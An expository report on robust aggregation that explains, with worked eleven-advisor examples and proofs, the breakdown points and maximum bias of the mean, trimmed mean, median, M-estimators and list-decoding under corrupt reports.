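# Breakdown points: how many corrupt advisors a median, a trimmed mean or Krum can withstand

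## Combining reports when some advisors may say anything

Robust aggregation is the study of how to combine several reports of one quantity into a single answer when some of the reports may be wrong in any way. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, mostly to handle bad measurements. Computer scientists took it up to keep large systems running when some machines fail. Both fields commonly measure a rule's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupt reports that can push the rule's answer arbitrarily far from the truth.

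An advisor is any source that sends a report, such as a person, a sensor, a computer model, or one machine among many in a shared computation. Each of n advisors sends a collector one number as its estimate of the same unknown quantity. Of these advisors, f are corrupt and may report anything. The other n − f are honest and report their own best estimates, which still contain ordinary errors and seldom agree exactly. The corrupt fraction is ε = f/n. The collector cannot tell which advisors are corrupt and has no independent way to check the answer, so its only defense is the aggregation rule, a fixed function that turns the n numbers into one.

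An advisor can count as corrupt without lying. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which studies many machines sharing one computation, lists stalled processes and skewed shares of the data among the practical causes of arbitrary reports. If a machine's report never arrives, the server in the paper's model records a zero, which can be as wrong as any other number.

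Computer scientists call a corrupt advisor "Byzantine". The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. It shows that, with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so eleven generals could cope with at most three traitors. That threshold does not apply to the collector's problem, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, whereas here every report goes to a single collector whom everyone trusts.

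### One false report and the mean

If eleven advisors honestly report 95, 96, 97 and so on up to 105, the mean of their reports is 100. If the advisor who would have reported 95 is corrupt and reports 1,195 instead, the total rises from 1,100 to 2,200 and the mean doubles to 200. The collector's answer is then nearly twice the highest of the ten honest reports, which all lie between 96 and 105.

For the mean to be 200, the eleven reports must total 2,200. The ten honest reports total 1,005, so the corrupt advisor reports the difference, 1,195. The same calculation works for any other target. To make the mean minus one million, the corrupt advisor reports −11,001,005.

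Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that takes a weighted sum. Write V₁, …, Vₙ for the reports and λ₁, …, λₙ for the weights, none of them zero, so that the answer is

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ.

Let advisor n be corrupt, and let U be whatever answer it wants. It reports

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Multiplying by λₙ and adding the other terms cancels everything except U. The proof works unchanged when each report is a list of numbers, because the corrupt advisor can do the same calculation for every entry.

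So giving a doubtful advisor less weight does not help. Suppose the collector gives the corrupt advisor in the example a weight of only 1% and splits the remaining 99% equally among the other ten. To get an answer of 200, the corrupt advisor now has to report 10,050.5 instead of 1,195. With a smaller weight, the advisor needs a larger false report to cause the same error, but nothing limits how large the report can be. Only a weight of exactly zero removes the advisor's influence, and Blanchard and colleagues remark that to set it, the collector would have to know which advisor is corrupt.

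The lemma applies only when the weights don't depend on the reports, so a rule that sets its weights from the reports could do better than the mean.

Adding advisors does not protect the mean either. With 1,100 advisors instead of eleven, a false report must be a hundred times further off to do the same damage, but nothing limits how far off it can be. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, prove a version of this for panels of AI judges, in which several language models score the same text and the panel's score is their mean. If one of N judges fails with probability α, and is off by NB/α whenever it fails, it shifts the panel's score by B on average. Among the eleven advisors in the example, one who is corrupt one time in ten, and then reports a value 11,000 too high, shifts the mean by 100 on average.

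Acharya and colleagues measured how often their software could not read a judge's reply and therefore recorded it as all zeros. Across thirteen judges, the share of such replies averaged 0.59% on one benchmark and 3.38% on another, and it reached 33% for the smallest model on multilingual prompts. These rates are too high to ignore, but the scores are on a bounded scale, and the theorem about unlimited error requires false scores of unlimited size. Replacing the 95 with a zero would lower the mean of the eleven advisors to about 91.4, which is bad but far from disastrous.

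### Sorting the reports: the median and the trimmed mean

Two old rules get around the lemma by sorting the reports before doing anything else.

The median is the middle report when the n reports are arranged from lowest to highest. If n is odd, it is the report in position (n + 1)/2, which for eleven advisors is the sixth. If n is even, any value between the two middle reports qualifies, and a common convention takes the point halfway between them. The MIT lecture notes *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) state that with three or more reports, moving the largest one further out leaves the median unchanged but can move the mean by a large amount.

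The trimmed mean discards the k lowest and the k highest reports and averages the n − 2k that remain. The collector chooses k in advance. With k = 0 nothing goes and the rule is the plain mean; with eleven advisors and k = 5 only the sixth report survives and the rule is the median. Figure-skating panels have long used a mild version that drops the top and bottom scores. Libor, for decades the benchmark interest rate for loans between banks, used a stronger one: out of eighteen banks' quotes, the four highest and the four lowest went, and the average of the other ten became the rate. (Acharya and colleagues use the name "trimmed mean" for a rule that drops the reports farthest from the mean. That is a different rule, and the sorted version is the one meant from here on.)

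On the eleven advisors the rules compare as follows.

| Reports | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, 95 to 105 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,195 in place of 95 | 200 | 101 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 in place of 95 | about 91,000 | 101 | 101 |
| 0 in place of 95 | about 91.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,195 in place of 105 | about 199.1 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, the sorted list runs from 96 to 105, followed by 1,195. The median, the sixth number, is now 101. The trimmed mean drops 96, 97, 105 and 1,195 and averages 98 to 104, which also gives 101. The two rules agree here because the honest reports are evenly spaced; on uneven reports they usually differ. The third row shows why sorting works. The false report affects the result only through its place in the order, so once it is the highest, raising it further has no effect.

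The last row has the same false number as the second row, but the median does not move because the corrupt advisor's 1,195 replaces 105, another high report. In the second row, 1,195 replaces 95, a low report, which shifts the middle up by one position. The effect on the median depends on which honest report is replaced as well as on the false one.

### What corrupt advisors know, and how many there are

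Saying that some advisors may report anything doesn't specify how many there are, who picks them, or what they know when they choose a number. Researchers use three main assumptions, and results under one may not hold under another.

The simplest model of corruption assumes that up to f of the n reports are false and the rest are as the honest advisors gave them. It involves no probabilities, and the only question is how bad the combined answer can get. The table above assumes f = 1 throughout.

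Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, replaces the count of corrupt reports with a probability. Each report comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other, unknown distribution Q with probability ε, so the collector draws every report from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The number of corrupt reports is therefore random. Its expected value is εn, but, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, the model does not cap this number. In a small panel, corrupt reports can therefore outnumber honest ones even when ε is well below one half. With eleven advisors and ε = 0.3, the expected number of corrupt reports is 3.3, but there is about an 8% chance of six or more, which is a majority. With thousands of reports, the corrupt share settles close to ε, and the difference between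 fixing the count and fixing the probability mostly disappears.

Huber's model is also mild in how false reports are chosen. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) treats it as the weakest of three kinds of corruption, because whoever chooses Q can't see the honest reports, and each false report is then drawn independently from Q. Acharya and colleagues adopt this model for their AI judges and give each judge its own failure rate. This seems a fair description of software that occasionally returns something unreadable, though it wouldn't suit a group working toward a goal.

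A third assumption for such a group is that the corrupt advisors see everything and work together. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call their version the strong contamination model, in which an adversary inspects all n reports and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. Blanchard and colleagues likewise assume that corrupt machines may know the aggregation rule and the other machines' reports, and may collaborate.

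Two corrupt advisors who work together can defeat a rule that one alone can barely affect. Suppose the rule is to compute the mean of all the reports and answer with the single report closest to it. In the example, if one advisor is corrupt and the ten honest reports run from 96 to 105, the answer stays in that range whatever the eleventh report is, because a report far enough out to drag the mean away is itself too far from the mean to be picked. Now suppose the advisors who would have reported 95 and 96 are both corrupt. The nine honest reports add up to 909. If one corrupt advisor reports 9,091 and the other reports 1,000, the total is 11,000 and the mean is exactly 1,000, so the rule picks the report of 1,000. The first corrupt advisor gives up the chance of being picked in order to move the mean, and the second reports the value of the new mean. Blanchard and colleagues describe this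 attack in general form.

Seeing the other reports gives a corrupt advisor a separate and often smaller advantage. The advisor must know the total of the honest reports to make the plain mean exactly 200. But an advisor who guesses that the others average 100 would report 1,200, and the mean would come out at about 200.5.

Until recently, it was an open question whether corrupters in general gain power by seeing the reports first. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, found that corrupters who see the sample and corrupters who must commit before it is drawn are equally powerful, provided the collector can gather a much larger sample and run the original method on a random part of it. The random selection makes most of the corrupters' planning useless. The size of the larger sample depends on how many different values a report can take.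 Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, found that when that number is infinite, a collector can solve some problems against corrupters who commit in advance but not against corrupters who look first, though they call their own example "somewhat contrived".

The equivalence is of little use for a panel of advisors, because Blanc and Valiant's theorem requires a sample size that grows with the fourth power of the original. For eleven advisors, that is 11⁴ = 14,641 before the theorem's other factors, which is more advisors than the panel could recruit.

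From here on, we therefore assume by default that up to f of the n reports are corrupt, and that the corrupt advisors know the rule, see every honest report and act together. For a fixed rule, this gives the same worst case as limiting only the number of corrupt reports, because a guarantee that holds for every possible set of f false numbers already covers the set that a well-informed group would choose. The assumption is somewhat pessimistic about ordinary faults, which rarely arrive in the most damaging combination. We label results that rest on Huber's model, because a guarantee for a fixed number of corrupt advisors can fail when that number is random. For example, if each of eleven advisors is corrupt independently with probability ε = 0.3, a guarantee against five corrupt advisors doesn't cover the roughly one occasion in thirteen when six or more are corrupt.

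## What the breakdown point is, and why it stops at one half

One corrupt advisor can set the mean to any value but can barely move the median. A rule's breakdown point is the fraction of corrupt advisors it can withstand, so a collector can compare rules before any reports arrive.

### From Hampel's thesis to a count of reports

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the term "breakdown point" in his 1968 doctoral thesis. His *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971) then defined it for a sequence of estimators, with one rule for each number of reports. J. L. Hodges had already studied the "tolerance of extreme values" of several estimates in 1967. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel acknowledges his debt to Hodges but considers Hodges's concept much more limited and points out that Hodges's paper never uses the words "breakdown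 point".

Hampel wanted the breakdown point to accompany his influence function, which estimates how far a small share of bad data moves an answer. The estimate is linear, so twice the bad data gives twice the estimated shift. For many rules, the true shift becomes infinite at some finite share of bad data, and Hampel needed to know that share to judge how far to trust the estimate. His rule of thumb was that the estimate is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

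His definition concerns distributions. It starts from the distribution that an endless supply of honest reports would have, and the breakdown point is the smallest distance by which that distribution must change before the answer can leave every bounded region. The distance he chose, the Prohorov distance, takes account of a few gross errors and also of many tiny ones, such as rounding. This is hard to apply to a panel of eleven. David Donoho in 1982, and Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983, put forward a simpler version that needs no distribution at all. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it as follows. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the honest reports and T the aggregation rule. Then

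breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) · min { k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞ },

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over every list y that differs from x in at most k places. So k is the smallest number of advisors who, by changing their reports, can move the answer further than any limit one might name. No single false list has to produce an infinite answer. It's enough that for every limit there is some list that exceeds it.

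Davies and Gather argue that replacing the infinity in the formula with some large number would make the definition less simple. They compare it to a derivative, which takes a limit to describe how a function behaves over small but finite steps. Because the formula uses infinity, the breakdown point ignores the size of any bounded error. If k corrupt advisors can shift one rule by at most 5 and another by at most 5,000, neither rule counts as broken.

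The formula keeps the panel at n advisors and lets some of them change their reports, which suits a fixed panel whose members someone might bribe. Statisticians also use a version that adds m false reports to n honest ones, making the corrupt fraction m/(n + m). This suits an open panel to which anyone can send a report. The two versions give slightly different fractions. If newcomers join eleven honest advisors, ten of them cannot break the median, because the middle of twenty-one reports is the eleventh, which is still honest. An eleventh newcomer breaks it, at a fraction of 11/22, or exactly one half. When corrupt advisors replace honest ones on a panel of eleven, six are enough, a fraction of 6/11.

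Authors also disagree about whether the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupt reports that breaks a rule or the largest fraction that the rule withstands. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses the largest. Under that definition the mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median of eleven reports has 5/11, whereas Donoho and Huber's definition gives 1/11 and 6/11. The two fractions always differ by 1/n, which is large for a small panel and negligible for a thousand reports. This report always uses the smallest fraction that breaks the rule, under replacement.

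### The mean, the trimmed mean and the median

One corrupt advisor can break the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n. Taking the lowest or highest report does no better, since one advisor can move either one arbitrarily far.

The trimmed mean sorts the n reports, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest. If at most k advisors are corrupt, at least one of the k + 1 lowest reports is honest, so the report in position k + 1 is no lower than the lowest honest report. By the same argument from the top, the report in position n − k is no higher than the highest honest one. The reports that remain after trimming all lie between these two positions, so their average lies within the range of the honest reports, whatever the corrupt advisors wrote.

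If k + 1 corrupt advisors all report the same enormous number H, the rule drops k of these reports and keeps one, with weight 1/(n − 2k) in the average. Raising H raises the answer without limit. The breakdown point of the trimmed mean is therefore (k + 1)/n.

The median needs no separate proof, because it is the trimmed mean with k as large as possible. If n is odd, k = (n − 1)/2 leaves one report, and the breakdown point (k + 1)/n is (n + 1)/(2n). If n is even, k = n/2 − 1 leaves the two middle reports, and the breakdown point is 1/2. Both cases fit the formula ⌈n/2⌉/n, where the brackets mean rounding up.

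In the example, let the f advisors who would have given the lowest reports all report 1,000,000 instead.

| Corrupt advisors f | Trimmed mean, k = 2 | Trimmed mean, k = 4 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | lost (142,945) | 103 | 103 |
| 4 | lost | 104 | 104 |
| 5 | lost | lost (333,403) | 105 |
| 6 | lost | lost | lost (1,000,000) |

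With f corrupt advisors, each rule gives 100 + f until it breaks at f = k + 1, which is three, five and six for the three rules. At f = 3, the trimmed mean with k = 2 drops 98, 99 and two of the false reports, then averages the six numbers from 100 to 105 with the remaining 1,000,000. The median has not broken at f = 5, but it equals 105, the highest honest report.

No position in the sorted list withstands more corrupt reports than the middle one. The MIT notes prove that the report in position j withstands at most the smaller of j − 1 and n − j corrupt reports. For example, a collector who always takes the second-lowest of eleven bids can withstand only one corrupt bidder.

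### Rules that look for agreement

The mean is the answer t with the smallest total of squared distances (xᵢ − t)² to the reports, and the median is an answer with the smallest total of plain distances |xᵢ − t|. Statisticians call any rule that minimizes a total penalty of this sort an M-estimator. Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the breakdown point is one half if the penalty is symmetric and its slope never decreases and stays bounded, as with the plain distance. If the penalty levels off, so that a very distant report adds no more to the total than a fairly distant one, the breakdown point is typically a little below one half.

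A penalty that levels off is attractive because a distant report then has no pull on the answer. One example is min{((xᵢ − t)/c)², 1}, the squared distance between report xᵢ and answer t in units of a chosen width c, capped at 1. Let c = 20, and suppose f of the eleven advisors are corrupt and report 1,000,000. An answer near 1,000,000 has a penalty of 1 for each of the 11 − f honest reports. An answer near 100 has a penalty of 1 for each corrupt report, plus at most 0.275 in total because the honest reports differ slightly. At f = 5 the rule stays near 100, where the total penalty is less than 5.3, compared with 6 near 1,000,000. At f = 6 it jumps to 1,000,000.

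With c = 2, three corrupt advisors can break a rule that withstood five when the width was 20, because an answer can be close to only about four honest reports at a time. If the advisors who would have reported 95, 96 and 97 report 1,000,000 instead, the best answer among the honest reports is 101.5. Its loss is 8.25, made up of 3 for the false reports, 4 for the four honest reports too far away, and 1.25 for the four nearby. An answer of 1,000,000 has a loss of only 8, so the rule chooses it.

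In a comment printed with Davies and Gather's paper, David Tyler gives Huber's formula for the breakdown point of this family when false reports are added to honest ones. If the penalty is scaled to level off at 1, and A is the smallest total penalty that any answer can achieve on the n honest reports alone, the breakdown point is (1 − A/n)/(2 − A/n). For the eleven honest reports, A is 0.275 at width 20 and 8.25 at width 2, which gives breakdown points of 0.49 and 0.20. Tyler finds it curious that the breakdown point rises towards one half as the width grows, even though the rule looks more and more like the mean. He doubts that a higher breakdown point always means a better rule within this family.

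He also points out that these rules break only when false reports form a compact cluster. Suppose nine of the eleven advisors are corrupt and each names a different, far-off number, while the two honest ones report 100 and 101. At width 2, an answer of 100.5 has a loss of 9.125 and an answer beside any lone false report has a loss of 10, so the rule gives 100.5. This protects against random faults, but corrupt advisors who act together can break the rule by agreeing on a number.

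### The proof that one half is the limit

The rules so far are all translation equivariant, which means that if every advisor raises their report by c, the answer rises by c. A collector would usually want this property, because without it the answer could depend on where a scale puts its zero. For example, a panel that reports a temperature in kelvin should get the Celsius answer plus 273.15.

No translation-equivariant rule has a breakdown point above ⌈n/2⌉/n. The argument needs only one well-chosen list of reports. Let m = ⌈n/2⌉ and let x be the honest reports.

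1. Suppose that m corrupt advisors cannot break the rule T. Then some number B exists such that T(y) lies within B of T(x) for every list y that differs from x in at most m places.
2. Make a list y by leaving the first n − m reports of x as they are and raising the other m by c. It differs from x in m places, so T(y) lies within B of T(x).
3. Make a list z by lowering every report in y by c. The last m reports return to their honest values, and the first n − m now stand c too low. So z differs from x in n − m places, which is no more than m, and T(z) also lies within B of T(x).
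4. By equivariance T(z) = T(y) − c, so the two answers lie exactly c apart. Since both lie within B of T(x), they are at most 2B apart, and c can be no larger than 2B.
5. Nothing in the construction limits c. Choosing c = 3B contradicts step 4, so the number B cannot exist, and m corrupt advisors do break the rule.

Only step 3 requires at least half of the panel to be corrupt, because it needs n − m ≤ m. With fewer corrupt advisors, z would differ from x in too many places for the bound to apply.

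For the eleven advisors, let m = 6 and c = 1,000. The collector receives 95, 96, 97, 98, 99 and then 1,100 to 1,105. Perhaps the truth is about 100 and six corrupt advisors added 1,000 to their honest reports, or perhaps it is about 1,100 and five corrupt advisors subtracted 1,000 from honest reports that ran from 1,095 to 1,105. The list is the same either way, so any rule must give the same answer. The median gives 1,100, which is right if five advisors lied and wrong if six did. With ten advisors split five against five, neither group has a majority to determine the median. Hannu Oja, another commentator on Davies and Gather, writes the even case as an identity in which raising one half of the reports by c gives an answer exactly c higher than lowering the other half by c. At least one of the two answers must then be c/2 or more away from the honest one.

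Each corrupt advisor in this proof simply adds the same fixed amount to an honest report. The corrupt reports therefore differ from one another exactly as much as honest reports would, and a collector who looks for suspicious patterns within either half of the panel finds none.

Davies and Gather worried that the proof depends too much on this perfect copying. Their example is a list containing the reports 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the same three raised by λ. Every translation-equivariant rule must break on this list as λ grows. If one of the raised reports is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two groups no longer match, and one can easily define an equivariant rule that survives. The median still breaks, so something other than equivariance must explain why one half describes it so well. Davies and Gather call the connection between equivariance and the one-half limit "fragile".

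Two commentators, Peter Rousseeuw and Hampel, are less troubled. Rousseeuw answers that breakdown is a worst-case idea, so one list on which a rule breaks down is enough, and that the median's behavior on the other list follows from its monotonicity, meaning that raising a report never lowers the median. Hampel guesses that the surviving rule has a breakdown point of only 0.005 under his own distance, which allows for rounding. This is presumably because moving 1.5 and 1.51 by 0.005 each makes the two groups match again. A rule that depends on a discrepancy of 0.01 would be a poor defense for a collector whose advisors round their reports.

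### Why a constant answer never breaks

If a collector ignores the advisors and always answers 75, no number of corrupt reports can change the answer. By Donoho and Huber's definition this rule never breaks, and statisticians assign it a breakdown point of 1. Step 4 of the proof fails for this rule, because raising every report by c leaves the answer at 75.

The example of 75 comes from Davies and Gather, who imagine a law requiring German insurance companies to use it as the life expectancy of every man. The companies would notice the effect but survive it. A required value of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from men's actual life expectancy. Both constants have the same breakdown point, so it can't be used to distinguish a harmless constant from a ruinous one.

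The ceiling of one half therefore applies to rules that don't favor a particular number. Davies and Gather write that they know of no case, apart from those based on equivariance, in which anyone can show that reasonable rules must have a breakdown point below 1. For example, they take an ordinary rule T for n data points and cut its answer off at −n and n. The cut-off rule never leaves that interval, so it never breaks down, and since the interval widens as data accumulate, it still finds the right answer in the long run. Xuming He, commenting on the paper, accepts this as legitimate mathematics but thinks it violates the spirit of the breakdown point, and he suspects a misuse when someone claims a breakdown point of 1.

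Others have tried to repair the definition so that constant rules would fail. Tyler and Oja each suggest counting a rule as broken once corrupt data can drive its answer to the edge of its possible values. A constant rule has only one possible value, so it would always be at the edge. Marc Genton and André Lucas propose that a rule breaks when its answer no longer depends on the honest data. Davies and Gather reply that their cut-off rule also passes this test if one adds to its answer the average of the sines of all the data, divided by n. The added term shrinks to zero as n grows but always depends slightly on the honest reports. They also object that Genton and Lucas's definition ignores how far the answer has moved. This objection seems right for a panel of advisors, because the collector wants an answer near the truth, and an answer that varies with the honest reports may still be far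 from it.

Equivariance also explains why the ceiling can be lower for other quantities. A measure of how much the advisors disagree should double when all distances between the reports double, so the relevant transformations stretch the reports instead of only shifting them. Stretching leaves one point where it is, and any reports tied at that point don't move. If Δ is the largest share of reports that can stay in place, which here is the largest share tied at one value, Davies and Gather's theorem puts the ceiling at ⌊(n − nΔ + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. A plain shift moves every report, so Δ is zero and the formula gives the familiar ⌈n/2⌉/n.

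Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, illustrate this with eleven numbers: 1.0, 1.1, five copies of 1.3, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. Their theorem limits the breakdown point of any equivariant measure of spread to 3/11 on this list. The popular median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the reports from their own median, has a breakdown point of only 1/11. If one corrupt advisor changes 1.0 to 1.3, six of the eleven reports are equal, and the measure drops to zero. Zero counts as breakdown for a measure of spread because people divide by it. A collector who discards every report more than three such deviations from the median would then discard all but the six identical ones. Advisors who round their reports produce such ties.

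### Leaning on a default answer

Davies and Gather note that someone who knows the range of possible values in advance can use it to get a breakdown point of 1. Suppose the collector is sure the truth lies between 0 and 200, takes the median, and moves it to the nearer end of the range if it falls outside. Even with all eleven advisors corrupt, the answer is at most 200 off. That limit comes entirely from the collector's knowledge, and a tighter range gives a tighter limit. But if the range is wrong and the truth is 500, the collector answers 200 even when all eleven advisors honestly report 500.

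A collector can also partly trust a default by adding m copies of it to the reports and taking the median of all n + m numbers. With eleven advisors and an even number of copies, the median has (10 + m)/2 numbers on either side, so corrupt advisors can push it away without limit only if there are more than (10 + m)/2 of them. Each pair of copies lets the panel withstand one more corrupt advisor.

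If the default is far from the truth, however, its copies add to the effect of the false reports. Suppose the honest reports lie near 1,000, the default is 90, and the corrupt advisors report very low numbers. The copies and the false reports are then both at the bottom of the sorted list, and they control the middle as soon as f + m exceeds (10 + m)/2. The answer is sure to stay among the honest reports only if f is at most (10 − m)/2, so every two copies reduce the tolerable number of corrupt advisors by one. With a default of 90 and the usual reports of 95 to 105, the trade-off is as follows.

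| Copies of the default | Most corrupt advisors before the answer can move without limit | Most corrupt advisors for which the answer stays among the honest reports, however wrong the default | Answer if all eleven are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 98 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 96 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 95 |
| 12 | never moves | none, even if all are honest | 90 |

With ten copies the rule withstands ten corrupt advisors out of eleven. The answer then always lies between the default and the one honest report, but it can still be far from that report. If the honest report is 1,000, the answer may be 90. With twelve copies the advisors no longer affect the answer, and the rule is the constant of the previous section.

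A default is therefore worth using when the collector has good independent reason to think it is near the truth, such as last year's audited figure for a quantity that changes slowly. It is of little use if it comes from the same people who might be corrupting the panel. Some scales are already bounded, such as probabilities between 0 and 1. The breakdown point in its original form isn't useful on these scales, because no answer can move without limit.

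### A short list when honest advisors are a minority

The proof above also assumes that the rule returns a single number. When the collector receives 95 to 99 and 1,100 to 1,105, a rule could return both 97 and 1,102.5, and one of them would be close to the truth whichever group is honest. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant developed this idea, called list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). They assume that only a fraction α of the data, possibly well below one half, comes from the distribution of interest, and that the rest may be anything. They ask for a list that includes at least one accurate answer. The length of the list depends on α, not on the amount of data.

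In a simple version for single numbers, the collector knows that at least h advisors are honest and that honest reports differ by at most w. The collector finds a group of at least h reports that all lie within w of each other, records the midpoint of its lowest and highest reports, removes the group, and repeats until no such group remains.

Each removed group contains at least h reports, so the list has at most n/h entries. The search cannot stop while all the honest reports remain, because they would form a group themselves. At least one removed group therefore contains an honest report. The halfway point of that group is within w/2 of this report, which is within w of every other honest report. So some entry on the list is within 1.5w of every honest report, no matter what the corrupt advisors do.

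Suppose h is 4, w is 10, and only four of the eleven advisors are honest. They report 98, 99, 101 and 102, while four corrupt advisors report 500 and three report 1,000. The median is 500. The list contains 100 and 500, since the three reports of 1,000 are too few to form a group. The corrupt advisors can still shift the good entry. If three of them report 112, the collector may group these with the honest 102, which puts 107 on the list and leaves too few honest reports for another group. The entry is then 7 worse than before, though still well within the guaranteed 15.

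The list cannot be much shorter than n/h, because the corrupt advisors can copy the honest group around several distant values. With eleven advisors, four of them honest, the seven corrupt ones can make one full copy. If four of them report 498, 499, 501 and 502, the two groups have the same shape and size, and nothing in the reports distinguishes the honest group. The list needs an entry for each group, because either could be the honest one.

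For the same reason, choosing an entry from the list requires information from outside the panel. A method that makes the list and then picks from it, using only the same eleven reports, is still a rule that returns one number. If shifting every report by the same amount shifts its result by that amount, the ceiling of one half applies to it. Averaging the entries fails too, since the average of 100 and 500 is 300, which matches neither.

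Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant study one such source in their semi-verified model, where the collector also has a small set of data known to be genuine. For a single number, the list adds nothing to such data in the worst case. Suppose a trusted inspector can measure the quantity to within e. The inspector's figure is then within e of the truth, while the list entry nearest that figure is within 15 + 2e in the example, if the truth lies among the honest reports. The worst case arises because the corrupt advisors can place their false entry just close enough to the honest one that the inspector cannot tell them apart.

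The list is more useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A few trusted examples may be too few to estimate a thousand quantities at once, but enough to reject a proposal that gets most of them badly wrong. Similarly, a mechanic who gets two diagnoses from a divided panel can try the cheaper repair and see whether the engine starts.

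## The error that remains below the breakdown point

Five corrupt advisors out of eleven moved the median from 100 to 105 without breaking it. A collector who needed an answer within 1% of the truth still could not have used 105.

Statisticians measure this remaining error by the maximum bias, the largest systematic error that a given corrupt fraction can cause. Systematic error is the part that would persist on a panel so large that the honest advisors' random errors cancel out. The breakdown point is the corrupt fraction at which the maximum bias becomes infinite.

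### How far the median can move

Suppose the honest reports follow a normal distribution around the truth μ with standard deviation σ, the panel is very large, and a fraction ε of it is corrupt. To push the median up as far as possible, the corrupt advisors all report numbers above every honest one. Half of all reports lie below the median, and all of these are now honest. If the median stands at μ + b, a share Φ(b/σ) of the honest reports lies below it, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The honest reports make up 1 − ε of the panel, so

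(1 − ε) · Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, which gives b = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

*Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) gives an equation that covers a family of rules, and the median's formula is a special case. At ε = 20%, a fraction 1/(2 × 0.8) = 62.5% of the honest reports lie below the median, which is therefore 0.32σ too high.

| Corrupt fraction | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
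|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median's maximum bias, Huber's model | 0.14σ | 0.32σ | 0.57σ | 0.97σ |
| Median's maximum bias if corrupters choose whom to replace | 0.25σ | 0.52σ | 0.84σ | 1.28σ |

The formula applies to Huber's model, where whether an advisor is corrupted does not depend on what that advisor would have reported. In the second row, the corrupters see all the reports first and replace the lowest ones. This removes reports from below the median and adds reports above it, so the median rises to the point with a share 1/2 + ε of the original reports below it. The earlier tables for eleven advisors, in which the lowest reports became 1,000,000, used this harsher assumption.

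For small ε, the first row is approximately linear, b ≈ 1.25εσ. The slope, √(π/2), is the median's gross-error sensitivity, the maximum of Hampel's influence function. At 10%, the approximation gives 0.125σ, close to the true 0.14σ, but at 40% it gives only about half the true value.

### Why no other rule does better

Huber showed in 1964 that, for every corrupt fraction below one half, the median has the smallest maximum bias of any translation-equivariant rule. His proof, like that of the one-half limit, constructs a set of reports that two different truths could have produced.

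Let b be the median's maximum bias, and suppose the truth is either −b or +b. Draw a normal curve around each, scaled down so that the area under it is 1 − ε, and at every point keep the higher curve. That is the curve around +b to the right of zero and the curve around −b to the left, so the area under the combined outline is 2(1 − ε)Φ(b/σ). This equals 1 by the definition of b, so the outline is itself a possible distribution of reports.

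The outline contains the whole left-hand curve plus extra area of size ε, so the collector sees it if the truth is −b and corrupt advisors supply the extra area. The collector sees the same outline if the truth is +b and they supply the extra area on the other side. Any single answer is at least b away from one of the two truths. An equivariant rule has the same maximum bias wherever the truth lies, so that bias is at least b. For example, with σ = 3 and 20% corruption, no rule could distinguish a truth of 99.04 from one of 100.96.

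The formula for b does not contain the number of advisors. If the panel grows tenfold and the corrupt fraction stays the same, the median ends up at the same wrong point. New advisors reduce the bias only if the corrupt fraction among them is lower than among the existing ones. For instance, if only one of n advisors is corrupt, the maximum bias is about 1.25σ/n, which shrinks as honest advisors join.

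Fraiman and colleagues simulated how this error affects a collector who reports a margin of error. They used Huber's compromise between the mean and the median, which penalizes an answer by its squared distance from reports within 1.345 standard deviations and by its plain distance from those farther away. This limits the pull of any remote report. At each setting, they generated 10,000 samples, placed the false reports four standard deviations above the truth, and computed the usual 95% interval for each sample.

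With 10% corruption, the interval contained the truth in 91% of samples of 20 reports, 67% of samples of 100 and 39% of samples of 200. Between 20 and 200 reports, the intervals shrank to a third of their length, but the estimate was still too high. With 20% corruption and 200 reports, essentially none of the intervals contained the truth.

They then worked out the narrowest interval of this kind that allows for the bias. At 10% corruption and a 95% guarantee, its margin is 0.62σ on either side for 20 reports, 0.36σ for 100 and 0.24σ for 500. No number of reports can bring the margin below 0.14σ.

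Which error matters more therefore depends on the size of the panel. The median of eleven honest reports has a random error of about 0.37σ, well above the 0.14σ that 10% corruption could add. The two are equal at about 100 advisors, and beyond that the corruption matters more. These figures assume that each advisor reports a single number once. The error can grow when each report has many components, and it can build up over many rounds of reports.

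### What the median costs when nobody is corrupt

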